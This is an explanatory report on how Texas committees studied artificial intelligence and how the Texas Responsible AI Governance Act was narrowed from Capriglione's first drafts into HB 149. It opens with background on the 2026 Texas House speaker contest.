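Downey (2026) reported in *Democrats flip Texas House amid generational wave* that Democrats won control of the House on November 3, 2026, for the first time in more than two decades. The count at the time pointed to 83 seats against 67. Longoria, who had run for speaker in 2020, was soon involved in the new contest for the post. A Republican member told the Texas Tribune that Longoria had asked the member to hold back support while the race took shape, though Longoria was not yet pitching himself.

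Leach may not return to the House, because his election-night lead is not a final result. He was still a member in August, when *Tex Rep. Jeff Leach once tried to impeach Ken Paxton* (Love, 2026) covered his endorsement of Paxton for the U.S. Senate. On election night he led the Democrat Jordan Wheatley by 203 votes, 42,566 to 42,363 (Morales, 2026, *Collin County Election Results*). Another Republican in the county, Keresa Richardson, led by only 134. On December 1, officials were recounting by hand a Collin County House race with a margin of seven votes (Jones, 2026, *Texas House race separated by 7 votes triggers hand recount*).

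Phelan, speaker from 2021 to 2025, chaired the Licensing committee under Burrows and sat on State Affairs. Longoria and Walle were also members of Licensing. In November 2026 Phelan joined the transition team of Senfronia Thompson, the Houston Democrat who says she has enough pledges to become the next speaker. *Three Former GOP Speakers Find New Role Helping Democrat Take Power* (Waltens, 2026) reports that two other former Republican speakers, Joe Straus and Dennis Bonnen, joined too. Phelan said he wanted to help restore the House's bipartisan traditions. He had earlier appointed Thompson to chair his select committee on youth health and safety, on which Capriglione also served.

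## Where it stood among Texas bodies, and what followed

The select committee was one of at least four Texas bodies that studied AI in 2024, and Capriglione helped lead two of them. In June 2025 Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which Capriglione had been drafting alongside this work. The act is much narrower than the first draft and leaves out most of the consumer protections that witnesses had asked the committee for.

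### The other bodies that studied AI

The AI Advisory Council is the easiest to mistake for the select committee, because Capriglione co-chaired it. The Legislature created the council in 2023 through House Bill 2060 to monitor the AI systems that state agencies build, use or buy, according to the Senate Committee on Business and Commerce's *Interim Report to the 89th Legislature* (2024). The council also had to assess whether the state needed an AI code of ethics. Both bodies could examine a state agency's chatbot, but a bank's loan software was outside the council's charge.

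On April 22, 2024, Phelan named five House members to a joint committee with the Senate on how media affect children, according to The Examiner's *Phelan announces appointments to Joint Committee to Study the Effects of Media*. Its list of media included AI, social media, video games and virtual reality. None of the five sat on the select committee.

| Body | Created by | Members | AI subject | Role |
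|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select committee | Speaker Phelan, April 2024 | Five representatives | Government and business use | Hold hearings, report and recommend |
| AI Advisory Council | House Bill 2060, 2023 | Co-chairs Capriglione and Senator Tan Parker, with others | State agencies' use | Monitor systems and advise |
| Senate Business and Commerce | The Senate, as a standing committee | Eleven senators; Charles Schwertner as chair | Government and business use, as one of nine interim charges | Recommend laws, and consider bills in session |
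| Joint committee on media and minors | House Bill 18, 2023 | Representatives and senators | Effects on children | Study health and development |

The Texas House of Representatives' list of 2024 charges for its standing committees does not mention AI. The closest was Business and Industry's charge to monitor the state's new data privacy law. The select committee was therefore the only purely House committee that Phelan directed to study AI that year.

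The work of the Senate Committee on Business and Commerce most resembled the select committee's. It took testimony on AI on August 27, 2024, between the select committee's two hearings, and 17 people spoke on the subject, according to its witness list. Three of them, Matthew Lease, Drew Hamilton and Renzo Soto, had already testified to the select committee in April, and a fourth, Ezequiel Silva, did so in October. Consumer Reports also testified to both committees, through different representatives. When a later bill resembles a witness's proposal, it is often hard to tell which committee the idea came through, if either.

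The senators also heard from people the select committee had not heard from. The Texas Workforce Commission described a chatbot for questions about unemployment benefits and warned of bias in AI-driven decisions. Musicians, record companies and film studios discussed unauthorized copies of performers' voices and faces. The insurance commissioner, Cassie Brown, reported that 70 percent of insurers were exploring AI for homeowners' insurance. The Senate Committee on Business and Commerce thought new standards for insurers might be necessary, while the health plans told the select committee five weeks later that existing rules were enough.

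The Senate report of December 20 also went further than the select committee's initial report, because the senators made recommendations in their own name. They wanted:

- a code of conduct for state agencies, and a report from each agency every two years on the AI it uses;
- disclosure by deployers of when and how they use AI;
- bias audits, with public results, in health care, finance, employment and insurance;
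- a right to appeal an AI-driven decision to a person;
- separate definitions of what developers and deployers are liable for;
- stronger protection for performers' identities.

### The first draft and House Bill 1709

Capriglione's autumn 2024 draft of the *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (Capriglione) was the strictest version. It kept his May framework's focus on consequential decisions about people, such as those on housing or jobs, but covered any system that contributed to one. He called these systems "high-risk".

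Suppose a large property company used AI to screen tenants. The software's developer would first have to give the company a written report on the system's limits, training data and known risks of discrimination. The company would have to assess the system's impact twice a year and assign a competent person to oversee its decisions. It would also have to tell applicants that they were dealing with AI and which factors the system used. An applicant could appeal the decision and demand an explanation. If the company found that the system had discriminated, it would have ten days to report this to the state and the people affected.

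The draft also banned some uses, including social scoring and reading people's emotions without their express consent. Individuals could sue over a banned use, but only for a court declaration or order, not for damages. The right to sue was surprising because Capriglione's slides in May had listed opposition to private lawsuits as a point on which respondents agreed.

The bill no longer allowed the lawsuits by December 23, when it became House Bill 1709. The text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws and bills, *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2024), also drops the emotion-recognition ban and the duty to assign a human overseer, and it cuts impact assessments to one a year. But some fines rose, including the maximum for failing to fix an ordinary violation, which went from $10,000 to $100,000.

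Two changes to definitions mattered as much as the cuts. The first draft counted a system as high-risk if it was one factor in a decision, while House Bill 1709 required it to be a "substantial factor", meaning it weighed more heavily than any other. The rules would not have covered a landlord who gave an AI score and a credit check equal weight.

The other change excluded people acting in an employment context from the definition of "consumer". But employment stayed on the list of consequential decisions affecting consumers, so a job applicant's protection would have depended on how a court reconciled the two provisions. Matthew Scherer had raised the subject of hiring with the select committee.

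### How House Bill 149 narrowed the plan

Capriglione started again with House Bill 149, filed on March 14, 2025. The early text in AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)* (2025) drops the high-risk category, along with the developer reports and impact assessments that depended on it. It still lets people appeal an AI decision that harms their health, welfare, safety or fundamental rights, and it adds a ban on using AI to censor political speech on online platforms.

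On May 21, the Senate Business and Commerce Committee voted 11 to 0 to report the *Committee Substitute for H.B. No. 149* (Capriglione, 2025), which no longer contained the appeal right or the censorship ban. In a report the previous December, the committee had recommended appeals, bias audits and disclosure by deployers. Schwertner, who signed that report as chair, sponsored the bill in the Senate. The committee evidently did not make those measures a condition of supporting the bill.

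| Provision | Draft, autumn 2024 | HB 1709, December 2024 | HB 149 as filed | HB 149 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special duties for high-risk systems | Yes | Yes, with a narrower definition | No | No |
| Impact assessments | Twice a year | Once a year | No | No |
| Who must disclose AI use | Businesses with high-risk systems | Businesses with high-risk systems | Mainly government agencies | Government agencies and health care providers |
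| Appeal and explanation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lawsuits by individuals | For banned uses | No | No | Expressly ruled out |
| Time to fix a violation | 30 days | 30 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Small businesses | Exempt | Exempt | Covered | Covered |

The bans in the final text, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, mostly depend on intent. Nobody may develop or deploy AI with the intent to encourage suicide, violence or crime, with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or with the *sole* intent of violating someone's constitutional rights. The ban on sexual images also came to depend on intent. The first draft and House Bill 1709 covered any system "capable of producing" illegal images of children, which could have included a general-purpose image generator. The act covers only systems whose sole intended purpose is to produce or distribute such material, and chatbots intentionally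 made to describe sexual conduct while posing as a child.

Other parts of the act apply only to government. Public bodies may not use AI for social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment or violates people's rights, and the act limits their use of AI to identify people from biometric data. In its last days in the Senate, the bill gained a definition of "governmental entity" that excludes universities and hospital districts. This exempted state medical institutions such as MD Anderson, which had testified to the select committee in October, from both restrictions.

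The act's notice requirement and its ban on social scoring apply mainly to government. This nearly reversed Capriglione's May 2024 framework, which applied only to business.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act. A company has 60 days after a written notice to fix a violation and avoid a lawsuit. If it does not, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation it could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not. A company also has a defense if it discovers a violation through its own testing or if someone else misused its system. State agencies can suspend a violator's license, but only after a court finding and the attorney general's recommendation.

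The act ties the attorney general's investigative demands to complaints made through a special web page, which the office had until September 1, 2026 to put online. Unless the page opened early, the office could not start investigations this way during the act's first eight months in effect. Agencies may also postpone duties under the act that the Legislature has not funded.

The act's "sandbox" lets companies test AI for up to 36 months without some state licenses or rules, although the bans still apply. This part changed little from the first draft.

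The House passed the bill on April 23, 2025 by 146 votes to 3, and the Senate passed an amended version on May 23 by 31 to 0. A week later, the House accepted the Senate's changes by 121 to 17. Abbott signed the bill on June 22. In a message attached to the signed copy of the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025), he noted that Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, with federal money at stake. He said he would direct agencies to protect that funding if the moratorium passed. Congress removed the moratorium from its budget bill before passing the bill in July, and the Texas act took effect on January 1, 2026.

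Texas was the fourth state with an AI law that applies across industries, after California, Colorado and Utah, according to *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, a report from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Abbott signed TRAIGA and four other AI bills on the same day, according to GovTech's *Texas Gov. Signs Multiple AI Bills Despite Federal Moratorium*.

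### How much of the testimony reached the law

The best direct evidence of the select committee's influence is the bill analysis from the Senate Research Center. Its opening statement of intent cites the committee for the claim that Texas could set standards for responsible AI. It then says that witnesses at the select committee and at a newer House committee had raised problems of privacy, bias and wrong decisions. But the analysis labels this passage the original statement of the bill's author or sponsor. If the words were Capriglione's, he was citing a committee he had chaired. In that case, the passage is much better evidence of how he justified the bill than of where its provisions came from.

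The passage also does not match the final act well. It describes AI systems that "may inadvertently" perpetuate bias, but the act bans only intentional discrimination, and under it, unequal results alone do not prove intent. TRAIGA would cover the biased hiring algorithm in Justin Brookman's testimony only if someone meant it to discriminate. In its favor, the intent standard gives companies more certainty about what is illegal and leaves existing civil rights laws in place, though those laws already applied when Brookman asked for audits.

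**Sexual images of children.** Lieutenant Steven Stone was concerned about AI-generated sexual images with no identifiable child. The Texas House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies named this problem in its introduction and cited 4,700 reports involving generative AI that a national tip line received in 2023. TRAIGA does not solve the problem because it relies on the Penal Code to define the illegal images. Senate Bill 20, a separate 2025 law, addressed it more directly by making it a crime to possess or promote obscene images that appear to show a child, whether the child is real, a cartoon or AI-generated.

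That is close to what Stone wanted, but it could have had sources other than his testimony. The attorney general's office had told the Senate committee in August about pursuing such cases. Police and prosecutors would have had good reason to raise the problem even if the select committee had never met.

**Election deepfakes.** TRAIGA did not change the 2019 law, which Andrew Cates had proposed extending to images, sound and text. Phelan's House Bill 366 would have required political advertisers to disclose altered media. The House passed it in 2025, but it did not become law. Phelan had himself been the target of the fake mailer that the committee discussed.

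**Disclosure of AI use.** The act requires government agencies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, and health care providers to tell patients when they use it in treatment. It does not cover an ordinary company's customer service bot, although Soto and Brookman, both witnesses before the select committee, had wanted companies to make such disclosures. The committee may still have helped put disclosure on the agenda.

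The committee's report was probably not the reason for the act's definition of AI, although the wording is very close to the newer international definition that the committee had described in May 2024. Capriglione, the committee's chair, copied the older Texas definition in his own draft that autumn, and House Bill 1709 and the first text of House Bill 149 used a third. The international wording entered the legislation about a year after the report, and he would probably have used it sooner if the report had been the reason for it.

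Insurers did better than consumer groups. In line with the health plans' testimony, the act does not authorize any agency other than the Department of Insurance to regulate insurance. It also exempts insurers from the discrimination ban if insurance law already covers them. The plans had wanted outside AI vendors held responsible for their own compliance, but the act lets vendors qualify for the same exemption. The bill as filed did not include the insurers' exemption, so lobbying during the session is at least as likely to explain it as testimony from the previous October.

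### Who deals with AI now

In 2025, Capriglione's new standing committee, Delivery of Government Efficiency, took over AI in the House. It could take testimony on an actual AI bill, which the select committee never had the chance to do. When Capriglione leaves, the committee will lose the member who led the House's work on AI from the first study to the final law.

Outside the House, TRAIGA created the Texas Artificial Intelligence Council, whose name is easily confused with that of the AI Advisory Council. It has seven members of the public, three chosen by the governor and two each by the lieutenant governor and the speaker. The council can study AI laws, recommend changes and train state and local agencies. The first draft and House Bill 1709 would also have let it make rules, including standards for ethical AI development. The final act forbids it to issue binding rules or guidance, so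 new obligations for companies would have to come from the Legislature.
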